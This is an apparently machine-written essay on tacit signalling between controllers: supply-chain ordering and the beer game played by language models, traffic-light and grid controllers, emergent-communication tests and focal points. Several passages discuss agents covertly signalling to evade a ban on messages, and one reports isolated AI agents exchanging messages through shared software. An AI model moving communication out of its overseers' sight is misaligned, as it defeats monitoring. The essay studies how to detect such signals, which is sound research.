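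A shop's order can exaggerate a change in its sales. Suppose a shop keeps enough stock, including goods on the way, to cover two weeks of expected sales, and forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last four weeks. Sales hold steady at 100 cases a week, then rise to 120. The forecast goes up by 5 cases and the stock target by 10, so the shop orders 130 cases: 120 to replace what it sold and 10 to reach the new target. A wholesaler that assumed the order matched the shop's sales would think sales had risen by 30 cases instead of 20.

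This growth in variability from customers to suppliers is called the bullwhip effect. If deliveries take L weeks and the forecast averages p weeks, the order is

order = D_new + (L/p)(D_new − D_old),

where D_new is the latest week's sales and D_old is the sales figure that has just dropped out of the average. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times that of sales, which works out to

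1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) gives this expression as a lower bound on the growth in variance. In the example, L = 2 and p = 4, so the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the wholesaler applies the same rule to the orders it receives, the variance of its own orders reaches 7.4 times that of sales. If a distributor then does the same, the variance reaches 24 times that of sales. A longer average reduces the effect but makes the shop slower to notice a real change.

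Larger swings do not necessarily mean less information. In Shannon's terms, the shop's rule is a distortion, and a wholesaler who knows the rule can reverse it. From an order of 130 and earlier sales of 100, the wholesaler calculates current sales as (130 + 0.5 × 100)/1.5 = 120. If the figure for earlier sales is wrong, the error shrinks to a third each time the wholesaler repeats the calculation for a new order.

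Some rules cannot be reversed this way. Suppose a shop smooths its orders by ordering 40% of this week's sales plus 60% of last week's. To work out this week's sales, the wholesaler has to subtract 60% of its estimate of last week's sales from the order and divide the result by 0.4. Any error in the estimate then grows by half every week, so an initial error of one case exceeds 50 cases after ten weeks.

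### The dispute over sharing sales data

Sharing sales data costs money, so it matters whether suppliers can work out the same information from orders. Lee, So and Tang (2000) used a model in which each week's demand depends partly on the last, and argued that a manufacturer benefits significantly when a retailer shares its sales data. Raghunathan (2001), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, used the same model and found the benefit insignificant. Lee, So and Tang had assumed that the manufacturer uses a simple forecasting method. A manufacturer that uses the full history of orders, and has the same demand model as the retailer, can work out most of what the sales data would add.

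Gaur, Giloni and Seshadri (2005), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain Under ARMA Demand*, used a broader family of models, in which demand can depend on past demand and past random shocks. They showed that the pattern of demand determines whether a manufacturer can infer demand from a retailer's orders or benefits only if the retailer shares its data. In their example, having the demand information, whether inferred or shared, reduced the manufacturer's safety stock by an average of 16%. For some other patterns, the manufacturer does best by using only the most recent orders. Giloni, Hurvich and Seshadri (2014), in *Forecasting and information sharing in supply chains under ARMA demand*, gave a test that a supplier can apply to its customer's orders to find out whether sharing would help.

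All these models assume that the retailer follows its ordering rule exactly. Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015), in *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, checked the theory against two and a half years of weekly data from a large drinks and snacks company. Adding sales data reduced the mean squared error of the company's order forecasts by 7.1% to 81.1%, although the theory predicted that the data would be worthless for 10 of the 14 products. The company regards a 10% improvement in forecasts as important.

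Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to planners' freedom to depart from the ordering rule. A planner who expects a promotion or a storm may order more than the rule requires. The supplier then receives a single number that reflects both customer demand and the planner's decision, and cannot fully separate the two. Cui and colleagues also found that knowing the retailer's ordering rule improved forecasts by about as much as having its sales data.

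This evidence suggests that ordinary orders lose information. Raghunathan's argument still holds for controllers that follow a fixed rule, as many automated ordering systems do, if the supplier knows the rule and can reverse it. In Chen and Gunduz's theory, a signalling controller adds a small term to its best action, and a planner's departure from the rule has the same form. A supplier could not tell from one such order whether the departure was a mistake, a private forecast or a signal.

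### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise about this problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides once a week how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Orders take a week to arrive and shipments take two.

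In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of a language model. The input to each copy listed its stock, its backlog, the order it had just received, and its own last order and delivery. In a second condition, a central program also sent every copy data on what customers had bought that week.

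| Players | Total cost over 20 weeks, nothing shared | Total cost with customer demand shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 |
| Student teams (average) | 3,207 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 |

A few student teams did very badly, which raised the average human cost. The median team's cost was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's, but only one of the 11 teams did better than Qwen. The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of the Qwen model. These models are small or older, so their costs are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 would achieve.

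The second column shows the savings from demand information that the orders didn't contain or that the models failed to extract from them. Sharing demand saved GPT-4o mini 38% but Qwen only 7%. Qwen may have inferred demand better from the orders, or used a steadier rule that depended less on knowing demand.

The models' own randomness adds noise to the orders. Long and colleagues repeated the game with customers buying exactly four cases every week, and the orders still differed from run to run, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain. In the ordinary game, taking a majority vote over 10 or 100 answers for each decision did not fix this variation. A factory that receives an unusually large order therefore has little way to tell whether customers are buying more or a model two stages away has placed an odd order.

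*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with DeepSeek and GPT models. Each arrangement was run 32 times for 20 weeks. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, even though the demand distribution was stable and known. The models gave too little weight to goods already on the way, so they ordered again before earlier orders arrived. Sharing stock levels reduced the variance for every team, and the average for GPT-5 fell from 31 to 14.

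In another test, a stronger model replaced a single player. When that player was the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer and the players shared no information, its own cost fell but the whole chain's cost rose above the original team's. Each player was trying to minimize its own cost, and the stronger model still had only distorted orders to work from.

How much communication helps smaller learned agents can depend on customer demand. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) separately trained a factory agent and a retailer agent, and had the factory report its stock truthfully, falsely or not at all. When demand was high, the reports made almost no difference. The pair scored 1,323 without reports, 1,317 with true ones and 1,335 with false ones, a spread of about 1%. When demand was low, the pair did best with true reports, which significantly benefited both agents. The useful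 information was the factory's stock, which the retailer could not infer from its own orders.

### Did any agent use its orders to inform another?

The upstream agents plainly reacted to orders. The wholesaler could learn about customer demand only through the retailer, so the retailer's orders were at least a cue. The measurements of cost and variance do not show that any agent chose an order because of what another would infer from it. The prompts gave the agents little reason to do so, since each was told to decide how much to buy based on its own stock and the order it had received.

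Training could provide a reason. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on all four roles, then gave each role its own copy. The average cost over 25 weeks fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

Costs may have been lower because the copies had learned compatible ordering rules. Copies of one model are likely to follow similar rules, and Cui and colleagues' results suggest that a supplier forecasts better when it knows its customer's rule. A retailer whose steady orders help the wholesaler plan also gets its own deliveries on time, so training could favour orders that are easy to interpret. But the lower cost is weak evidence of signalling, because the shared model also learned from four times as many decisions per game, and steadier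 orders would cut costs even if no copy inferred anything from them.

Deliberate signalling could add too little to costs to be noticed. A retailer could give odd and even orders different meanings while keeping its stock within one case of where it would otherwise be. At the game's prices, that would cost at most 20 over 20 weeks, not counting the effects of the other stages' reactions, which is less than 3% of even Qwen's total. The orders would carry one bit a week to the wholesaler, and each bit would reach the factory after three weeks if both stages in between passed it on.

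To look for such signals, researchers would have to change what the other stages can do and see whether the retailer's orders change, as in tests on trained traffic and grid controllers. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) already provides part of this design, since its version of the beer game uses fixed equations to decide the orders of every stage that the tested model does not control. Researchers could train one retailer with upstream stages that respond to a pattern in its orders and another with stages that ignore it. If only the first retailer produced the pattern, training would have selected the pattern for its effect on the other stages.

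## Traffic lights and grid controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Neighbouring traffic lights act on the same vehicles, and the solar inverters in one district act on the same voltage. Researchers now train both kinds of controller by trial and error in simulators, usually several at a time. A controller could therefore learn to pass information to its neighbours through the traffic or the voltage, if this improved its score. Good results alone don't show that a controller has learned to do this, because simple hand-written rules based only on queues also coordinate traffic lights.

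### Two junctions on one road

Suppose junctions A and B stand 500 metres apart, and every eastbound vehicle passes A and then B. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, describe how one junction feeds the next. The flow onto the road to B equals the flow that leaves A in that direction. In free traffic, the same flow reaches B's stop line after the time it takes to drive the road:

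Q_B(t) = Q_A(t − L/V),

where Q_A is the flow leaving A, Q_B is the flow arriving at B, L is the length of the road and V is the speed limit. At 50 km/h, the drive takes 36 seconds. A waiting queue moves off at about 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, or one every two seconds, so a green light of 20 seconds at A sends ten vehicles towards B in a group, or platoon. The first of them arrives 36 seconds later. If B's light is red, the ten vehicles become B's queue.

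The length of A's green light may depend on traffic that only A's sensors can detect, such as the queue on A's cross street. B's queue then carries some information about that cross street, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control began as a way to schedule radio networks. According to Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, Varaiya adapted it to traffic lights in 2013, as another group had done independently a year earlier. At regular intervals, the controller gives each permitted movement through the junction a weight:

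w = x − Σ r_p x_p.

Here x is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement, x_p is the number in each queue they could join at the next junction, and r_p is the share of drivers who will join that queue. The controller multiplies each movement's weight by the rate at which vehicles can make that movement. It then adds the results for each phase, a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, and chooses the phase with the largest total.

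Say 14 eastbound vehicles are waiting at A, 10 more are waiting ahead of them at B, and 7 are waiting on A's cross street, which leads out of the network. If all the queues discharge at the same rate, the eastbound pressure is 14 − 10 = 4 and the cross street's is 7. A gives the cross street a green light, although the eastbound queue is twice as long. Once B clears its queue, the eastbound pressure rises to 14 and A gives the eastbound traffic a green light.

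B may have kept its eastbound light red because of heavy traffic on its cross street, which A cannot measure. A's choice then depends on information that only B has, so the queue between them is a cue. It is not a signal, because B's rule does not account for how A will respond.

The rule works because it shrinks the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving one vehicle from a queue of x to a queue of y changes that sum by

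(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2,

so the sum falls fastest when vehicles move from the longest queues to the shortest. Varaiya proved that if any way of running the lights could serve the demand, with a little capacity to spare, then the expected change in the sum at each step is at most

k − ε|X|,

where |X| measures the size of all the queues together and k and ε are positive constants. Long queues therefore tend to shrink, and the average queue stays finite. The proof assumes that every road has unlimited room and that the share of drivers turning each way is fixed. On real streets, a full road can block the junction behind it.

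The max-pressure rule needs no communication with the rest of the network, as *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) points out, so in theory a city could introduce it one junction at a time. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) simulates a main road carrying extra traffic from a freeway. With ten max-pressure decisions per signal cycle, the queues held 75 vehicles on average, compared with 200 under fixed timing, and the drive between two freeway ramps took 475 seconds instead of 650.

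Cities have tried versions of the rule on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues describe a field trial in which a version that uses travel times instead of queue lengths cut journey times by 4% compared with an optimised timetable. Another version generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. The second trial provides little evidence about coordination because its rule did not account for congestion on the road ahead.

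### Self-organising lights

Max-pressure control reacts to vehicles that are already there. Lämmer and Helbing's rule also predicts arrivals, using the number of vehicles that have entered each road. It gives every approach to the junction a priority,

π = n / (τ_pen + τ + g),

where g is the green time needed to clear the approach, n is the number of vehicles that this green would serve, and τ is the time needed to switch the lights. The penalty τ_pen accounts for the cost of interrupting whichever approach now has the green. The approach with the highest priority gets the green light next.

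Suppose two vehicles are waiting at B on the road from A, four are waiting on B's cross street, and switching to either approach takes five seconds. Ignoring the penalty, the road from A has a priority of 2/(5 + 4) = 0.22, and the cross street has 4/(5 + 8) = 0.31. Then A's platoon of ten comes close enough to reach the stop line just as the two waiting vehicles clear it. The road from A now has 12 vehicles to serve in 24 seconds of green, so its priority rises to 12/(5 + 24) = 0.41. B switches to that road early enough for the platoon to drive through without stopping. When this happens at successive intersections along a street, it produces a green wave without anyone having programmed one.

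Coupling through queues can also make traffic unstable. Lämmer and Helbing describe two junctions with traffic in both directions, where each light stays green until its queue is empty and then serves the longest remaining queue. Either junction works well alone with this rule. When roads connect them, the queues grow without limit, because each light spends long periods showing green to an empty road while the vehicles it could have served are stuck at the other junction. Lämmer and Helbing added a second rule, which serves any approach whose queue has passed a critical length and limits how long each green can last. With both rules, the queues at both junctions stayed stable.

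They then simulated 81 junctions on an irregular grid. The average queue was much shorter than with a fixed 90-second cycle, up to the point where the first junctions ran out of capacity. The time between one green and the next, measured across all the lights, clustered around multiples of about 18 seconds, which the researchers describe as implicit coordination. The comparison favoured their method, because the fixed-time lights had random offsets and so no green waves. But the regular timing emerged from purely local rules, without any training.

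### Training together, operating apart

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a trained program replaces the hand-written rule. Each controller receives an observation, such as the queues at its junction, and chooses an action, such as the next phase. The simulator then moves the traffic forward and gives each controller a reward. The training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. *CROSS* (2026) describes a fully decentralised version, in which each junction acts on its own observation and receives its own reward. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026), a junction may also receive the current phases of its neighbours, and the links between controllers can change over time.

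Training several controllers at once is difficult because each one's surroundings change as the others learn. If controller A learns to release vehicles when controller B's light is usually green, and B then changes its timing, what A learned no longer works. A common solution is to train the controllers jointly and operate them separately. During training, a program called a critic receives information from all the controllers and estimates how much each action contributed to later rewards. Engineers remove the critic before use, and each controller acts on its own observations.

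Joint training can therefore adapt controllers to one another even if they never exchange messages in use. Controller A may have learned that B usually turns green about half a minute after a platoon sets off, and B may have learned how large A's platoons usually are. Cutting every data link when the lights go into service doesn't undo what they learned. Controllers that learn in the same simulator also adapt to each other's behaviour even if the critic is removed from training.

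*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of learned parameters for all the junctions in a network. The critic receives the neighbours' actions as well as their traffic, but only during training. The reward is the negative of the number of stopped vehicles on the roads into and out of the junction. If a road leads from junction A to junction B, A scores better when B clears the vehicles that A has sent. A's training therefore depends directly on how B responds.

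### What trained traffic lights achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with street layouts and traffic counts from three cities. The controllers chose a phase every five seconds for one simulated hour. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the heavier traffic in Jinan and Hangzhou and the lighter of two traffic levels in New York.

| Method | Jinan, 12 junctions | Hangzhou, 16 junctions | New York, 196 junctions |
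|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 346 | 359 | 1,507 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 |
| MPLight (learns from pressure) | 301 | 282 | 1,168 |
| CoLight (learns from neighbours' data) | 276 | 297 | 1,222 |
| SocialLight (learns each junction's contribution to its neighbourhood) | 218 | 289 | 772 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 |

CoordLight's travel times were 27% to 37% shorter than those of max-pressure control, and 3% to 13% shorter than SocialLight's. The simulator counted journeys still unfinished at the end of the hour as ending then, which probably makes the slowest methods in New York look better than they were. CoLight is trained and has access to neighbours' data, but its travel times were slightly longer than those of max-pressure control in Jinan and New York.

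These results are weak evidence of what controllers can do without messages, because each CoordLight junction receives its neighbours' traffic data while it operates. Encoding a queue length in the green phases would add little, since a data link already delivers that number.

Part of the gain also came from better measurement. Zhang and colleagues gave each controller more information about its own roads, including how many vehicles were still moving towards the queue and how far away the nearest one was. Adding the same information to SocialLight and to a simpler learning method shortened their travel times in New York too. A controller that can predict its own queue may improve traffic across the network without any new information about what neighbouring controllers will do.

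### Solar inverters, batteries and energy markets

Solar inverters on a local power grid can regulate voltage by adjusting reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy overall. Adjusting one inverter also changes the voltage at its neighbours, so the inverters share a physical state much as two junctions share a road. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulator for training inverter controllers to keep the voltage within a safe range across the whole grid. The simulated grids range from six inverters and 32 loads to 38 inverters and 337 loads.

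Some designs let controllers communicate a little. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), each battery's controller trains on local meter data, but the controllers exchange a minimal amount of information during operation. Without this exchange, similar controllers reading similar voltages could make all the batteries charge or discharge at once, with harmful effects.

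Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, went further by removing all messages between participants. They simulated a local energy market on a standard 34-node test grid and compared three learning algorithms under three arrangements: central training and control, joint training with separate operation, and fully separate training and operation. The best fully separate version reached 91.7% of the central controller's coordination score, and the balance between supply and demand varied 31% less than with joint training and separate operation.

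The researchers attribute the coordination to stigmergy, but the shared traces were not purely physical. Each controller received indicators for the whole system, such as congestion levels and reputation scores calculated from past behaviour. Someone has to compute and distribute these figures, so the controllers were not barred from messaging in the sense used here. The experiment supports the narrower claim that controllers can coordinate well without contacting one another if they all receive a good summary of the system.

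Salazar-Peña and colleagues also point to frequency as a natural medium for such learning, since every controller responds to a fall in frequency by generating more power or using less. This is mainly a shared response to an imbalance across the whole grid.

### Testing for learned signals

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication between trained agents. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that changing the message changes another agent's behaviour. Communication needs both because a receiver may ignore even a very informative message, a point the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also stresses.

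Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks a move and a table gives the payoffs. The agents could send each other messages without penalty before moving, and the payoffs changed at random every round. One agent appeared to announce its next move. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced the messages each agent received with random symbols. They measured how strongly an agent's messages matched its own next move, with zero meaning no connection.

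| Moves available to each agent | Match in normal training | Match with scrambled messages | Match with separate networks for messages and moves | Games in which the message had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The agents' messages matched their moves because one neural network produced both, and whatever it computed to choose the move also influenced the message. The match was about as strong when no message could arrive, so it could not have developed because the messages were useful. When separate networks produced the message and the move, most of the match disappeared.

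To measure listening, the researchers changed the message themselves and recorded how the receiver's choice of move shifted. They expressed the result as mutual information, the number of bits that the message supplies about the receiver's action. At the two junctions, an experimenter could make A send a long platoon or a short one with equal probability. If B extended its green 90% of the time after a long platoon and 10% of the time after a short one, the mutual information would be 0.53 bit, and it would be zero if B extended its green equally often after both.

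The experimenter has to calculate this separately for each traffic situation before averaging. B might extend its green after a long platoon when its cross street is empty, and shorten it when the cross street is full. If the data were pooled, the two responses could cancel out, and B would seem not to respond to A.

Scrambling the messages throughout training is a more reliable test of whether they are useful than switching them off in a finished system. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so switching the messages off may reduce performance even if they carried nothing useful. Agents trained with scrambled messages learn to work without them.

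### Applying the tests to a shared road

The claim that trained traffic and power controllers signal through the state they share is untested. Lowe and colleagues ran their tests on games with a separate message channel, and the traffic and power studies described above measured travel times, voltage, or the balance of supply and demand. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the claim by treating short and consistent travel times at each junction as a sign of coordination, but vehicles would move just as smoothly if each light had only adapted to its neighbours' habits.

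The tests also need changes before they can be applied to traffic lights. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and it is weaker still between two junctions, A and B, because B has to respond to the vehicles that A releases. A's green phases also depend on A's own queues, so any sensible pair of traffic lights passes both tests, including a pair running max-pressure control.

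A stricter experiment would keep B's workload nearly constant. A could send ten vehicles as either one platoon or two groups of five, and the researchers would check whether B does anything those vehicles do not require, such as clearing a different approach before a surge arrives. To test whether the pattern is useful, they could train the pair again with the grouping chosen at random. If travel times were worse than with normal training, in which A chooses the grouping, the connection between the pattern and A's private information had been helping.

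Even then, the pattern might be only a cue. To check this, as with the retailer in the beer game, the researchers would also have to train A beside a B that ignores the pattern, such as one on a fixed timetable.

A learned green wave is a borderline case of signaling. If training teaches controller A to release vehicles when controller B is likely to respond with a green light, training has selected A's timing for B's response, which meets the definition of a signal used here. But B gives the platoon a green light because the vehicles need one, as it would for vehicles from anywhere else. A check for controllers that evade a ban on messages should look for patterns that give B information beyond the presence of the vehicles.

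### Adaptation to predictable neighbours

Learned fixed timing is a simpler explanation for the reported gains than signalling. Suppose light A turns green at the start of every minute because its traffic is steady. Light B can learn to turn green 36 seconds later without receiving any information during operation, because A's timing never varies. Travel times fall and the lights look coordinated, but B would behave the same way if A's private observations had been different.

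The way researchers train traffic controllers encourages them to adapt to their neighbours' habits. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate set of controllers for each combination of city and traffic demand, then tested each set on the same combination with different random seeds. In one set of experiments, the controllers trained on one demand pattern in Hangzhou for 10,000 simulated hours, more than a year of continuous traffic. Training also included predicting the next queue lengths.

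Lowe and colleagues saw the same preference in their games. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate, although sending messages carried no penalty. Where their interests partly overlapped, each agent settled on a single move and adapted to the other's. Even when the payoffs changed every round, the messages added little, because an agent could predict the other's move about as well from the payoff tables alone. Lowe and colleagues note that agents can get a similar reward by learning a convention instead of communicating.

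Mutual adaptation is therefore the better explanation until someone runs a test that distinguishes it from signalling. Signalling is still possible, and is most likely to be useful when A has information that B needs and cannot measure in time, when no data link supplies that information, and when A's reward depends on what B does. *CoordLight* meets the last condition but has a data link. The fully decentralised set-up in *CROSS* has no data link, but it rewards each junction individually.

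Controllers may be able to signal to one another with little loss of performance. In the *CoordLight* simulations, every phase change requires two seconds of yellow light, long enough for about one vehicle per lane to pass at the usual discharge rate. Splitting one green phase into two as a signal would add only a few seconds of delay. The loss could be even smaller on a power grid. If the reward penalises voltage only when it leaves the safe range, an inverter could signal by varying the voltage within that range without lowering its score, so training would not discourage the pattern.

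## How a code can form without prior agreement

A rise in pressure or a dip in frequency can carry a message between controllers only if the sender and receiver link the change to the same fact. In power talk, engineers programmed that link into every converter. Controllers from separate designers have no such shared programming, so they would have to learn a convention by trial and error or arrive at the same one independently.

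### Lewis's signalling game

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described the problem as a two-player game. The sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Both benefit if the act suits the state.

The controllers of the two pumps on the water main can play this game. Each day A's reservoir is either low or full, with equal probability, and A's controller puts either a fast or a slow ripple in the pressure. B's controller then either speeds up its pump, which is right if A's reservoir is low, or holds its speed, which is right if the reservoir is full. Both controllers score a point when B's choice is right. At first neither ripple has a meaning, so B's controller is right half the time.

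Two codes would make B right every time. Fast can mean low and slow can mean full, or the other way round. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls each a signalling system. They are equally good, so B cannot tell from the rules of the game which one A will use.

Very simple learning can break the tie. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse a rule that works like drawing balls from urns:

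1. A has one urn for each state of its reservoir. Each urn starts with one ball marked "fast" and one marked "slow". A draws a ball from the urn for today's state and sends that ripple.
2. B has one urn for each ripple. Each starts with one ball marked "speed up" and one marked "hold". B draws from the urn for the ripple it measured and acts accordingly.
3. Both put their balls back. If B's choice was right, each adds another ball of the kind it drew.

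Suppose that on the first day the reservoir is low, A draws "fast" and B draws "speed up". A's urn for a low reservoir now holds two "fast" balls and one "slow", and B's urn for a fast ripple holds two "speed up" balls and one "hold". The chance that B is right the next day rises only from 50% to 51.4%. But the next success is about twice as likely to fit the code in which fast means low as the opposite code, so it will usually strengthen the link between fast ripples and a low reservoir that began by chance on the first day.

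Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that the urn rule always ends in one of the two perfect codes in this two-state game. This may take a long time, because each new ball changes the odds less as the urns fill up.

Larger games can end in a poor code. Suppose the reservoir can be low, half full or full, and A has three ripples. A might come to use the first two ripples for a low reservoir and the third for both of the other states. B is then right whenever the reservoir is low and half the time otherwise, or two-thirds of the time overall. If A tries the second ripple for a full reservoir, B takes it to mean low. Neither player scores or adds a ball, so the pair stays with the poor code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that learning can settle permanently on codes like this, and they give an example that reaches only 80% of the best possible score.

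They also assume that every state is equally likely. If A's reservoir were low on only one day in ten, B would be right 90% of the time by always holding its speed, so a code could add little.

### What an isolated controller may lack

The urn rule needs almost no intelligence, but the players can repeat the same game as often as they need to, which isolated controllers may not be able to do. Two pumps with one trial a day would get 365 trials a year, and many trained controllers stop learning before they go into service.

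The players also share a payoff and find out at once whether B was right. In *CROSS*, each traffic light has its own reward, which may not increase when the light passes information to its neighbour. On a real water main, the pressure an hour later depends on every tap in town, so a good choice by B can look bad.

The game also gives both players the same short list of signals. A real receiver would first have to discover which feature of the pressure matters, such as its level, the speed of a ripple or the time of day a ripple appears.

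A controller that learns this way has less need to suspect that somebody is listening than one that tries to reason its way to a code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out that the players may not realise they are in a communication game, since each only repeats what has been rewarded.

Language models can sometimes use a partner's work without being told about the partner. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on short arithmetic tasks, with a shared text store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both reached the joint answer in 48 of 50 runs. At least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs, but in only 1 of 50 when the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before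 submitting.

Those agents did not have to invent a code, because the task text already named the two halves C_A and C_B. Each agent stored its result under the name it was given, and its partner looked there. The entries were at least cues, but Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent wrote one for others to read. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged messages through shared software in July. However, text is a far easier medium than a physical quantity because its words already have meanings.

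### Published offers in Alberta's electricity market

Power producers in Alberta, Canada, had nearly everything that Lewis's players have. *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power* (Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, 2021) describes an hourly auction in which a few producers competed repeatedly and knew each other's costs and capacities. From July 2000 to May 2017, the system operator published the price and quantity of every offer within about ten minutes of the end of each hour. The list did not name the producers, but the province's market watchdog alleged that some of them identified themselves to rivals through distinctive patterns in their offer prices.

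According to the trade news site PYMNTS, the watchdog found ten instances since 2011 of companies manipulating the wholesale market. It argued that the hourly list revealed each company's competitive intentions. The system operator replied that the effect was "miniscule" in the long run. In December 2015, the watchdog asked the provincial utilities regulator to stop the list's publication. The regulator agreed in May 2017, and publication ended the next day.

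Producers could change their offers after seeing the list. Olmstead, who held a post at the watchdog, estimated with colleagues that these changes raised the average price over six years by $2.48 per megawatt-hour, or 4.2%. The estimate is good evidence that producers used the information, but it does little to show that they signalled. The study concerns unilateral market power, which is a producer's ability to raise the price by itself, and seeing rivals' offers can help a producer do that even if nobody intends to communicate.

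The medium in Alberta was market data, not a physical quantity. Producers could write exact numbers into it and read them back without noise, and changing the last digits of a price cost them almost nothing. Controllers that share a water main would find it much harder to establish a code.

### Focal points and language models

Controllers that have to act together only once cannot learn by trial. The economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate in this situation. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking would match one time in a hundred if they chose at random. In practice they match much more often, because many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone in this way a focal point.

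In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each group's score is the chance that two randomly chosen members give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means that half of all pairs match, and a score of 5 means that everyone gives the same answer. The table gives average scores for players told to match a partner.

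| Players | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models (Meta) | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | 1.92 | 2.14 |

Models from one family matched each other about as often as people did, or more often. A group combining Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions.

Models and people can also settle on different focal points. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When people had to guess a partner's choice, most said Florida, and about 55% of pairs matched. When the researchers told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and about 95% of pairs matched. With that instruction, the researchers had in effect supplied a convention. Without it,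 the models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Choosing the first option would not be a reliable way to coordinate two controllers that receive their sensor readings in different orders.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reported a wider gap between related and unrelated models. The models played a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the best result, but only if others cooperate too. Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0% among models from four different families and 52.2% among models from the same family. With one-word messages, the same-family rate rose to 100%. This is indirect evidence about codes, since a player in a stag hunt already knows which joint choice is best and may avoid it out of caution.

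*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested a game closer to Lewis's. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off without losing points. The other player, Bob, sees only the light. If he names the right animal, both gain 10 points, and if he names the wrong one, both lose 10. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Using the light scores better on average only if the players' codes match more than 75% of the time. Two strangers choosing a code at random match half the time and score zero on average.

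Pairs of different models mostly scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game its partner was GPT-5.2, which treated "on" as meaning dog. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. Newer and stronger models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

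The wording of a game can lead programs to the same code or to conflicting ones. In a similar game with the letters A and C and the numbers 1 and 2, programs written by different models agreed almost perfectly because they all matched the first letter to the first number. In the game with the animals and the light, some programs paired cat with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". A pressure reading has no name that two controllers could use in this way, but it has a natural order from low to high.

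### Codes based on cost

Some physical signals disturb the equipment more than others, and separate controllers could also use this difference to settle on a code. Suppose A's reservoir is low one day in ten, and A can either ripple the pressure or leave it alone. A disturbs the main on one day in ten if a ripple means low, but on nine days in ten if it means full. Any pair of controllers that has to keep the pressure steady should therefore prefer a ripple to mean low, even if it has had no contact with another pair.

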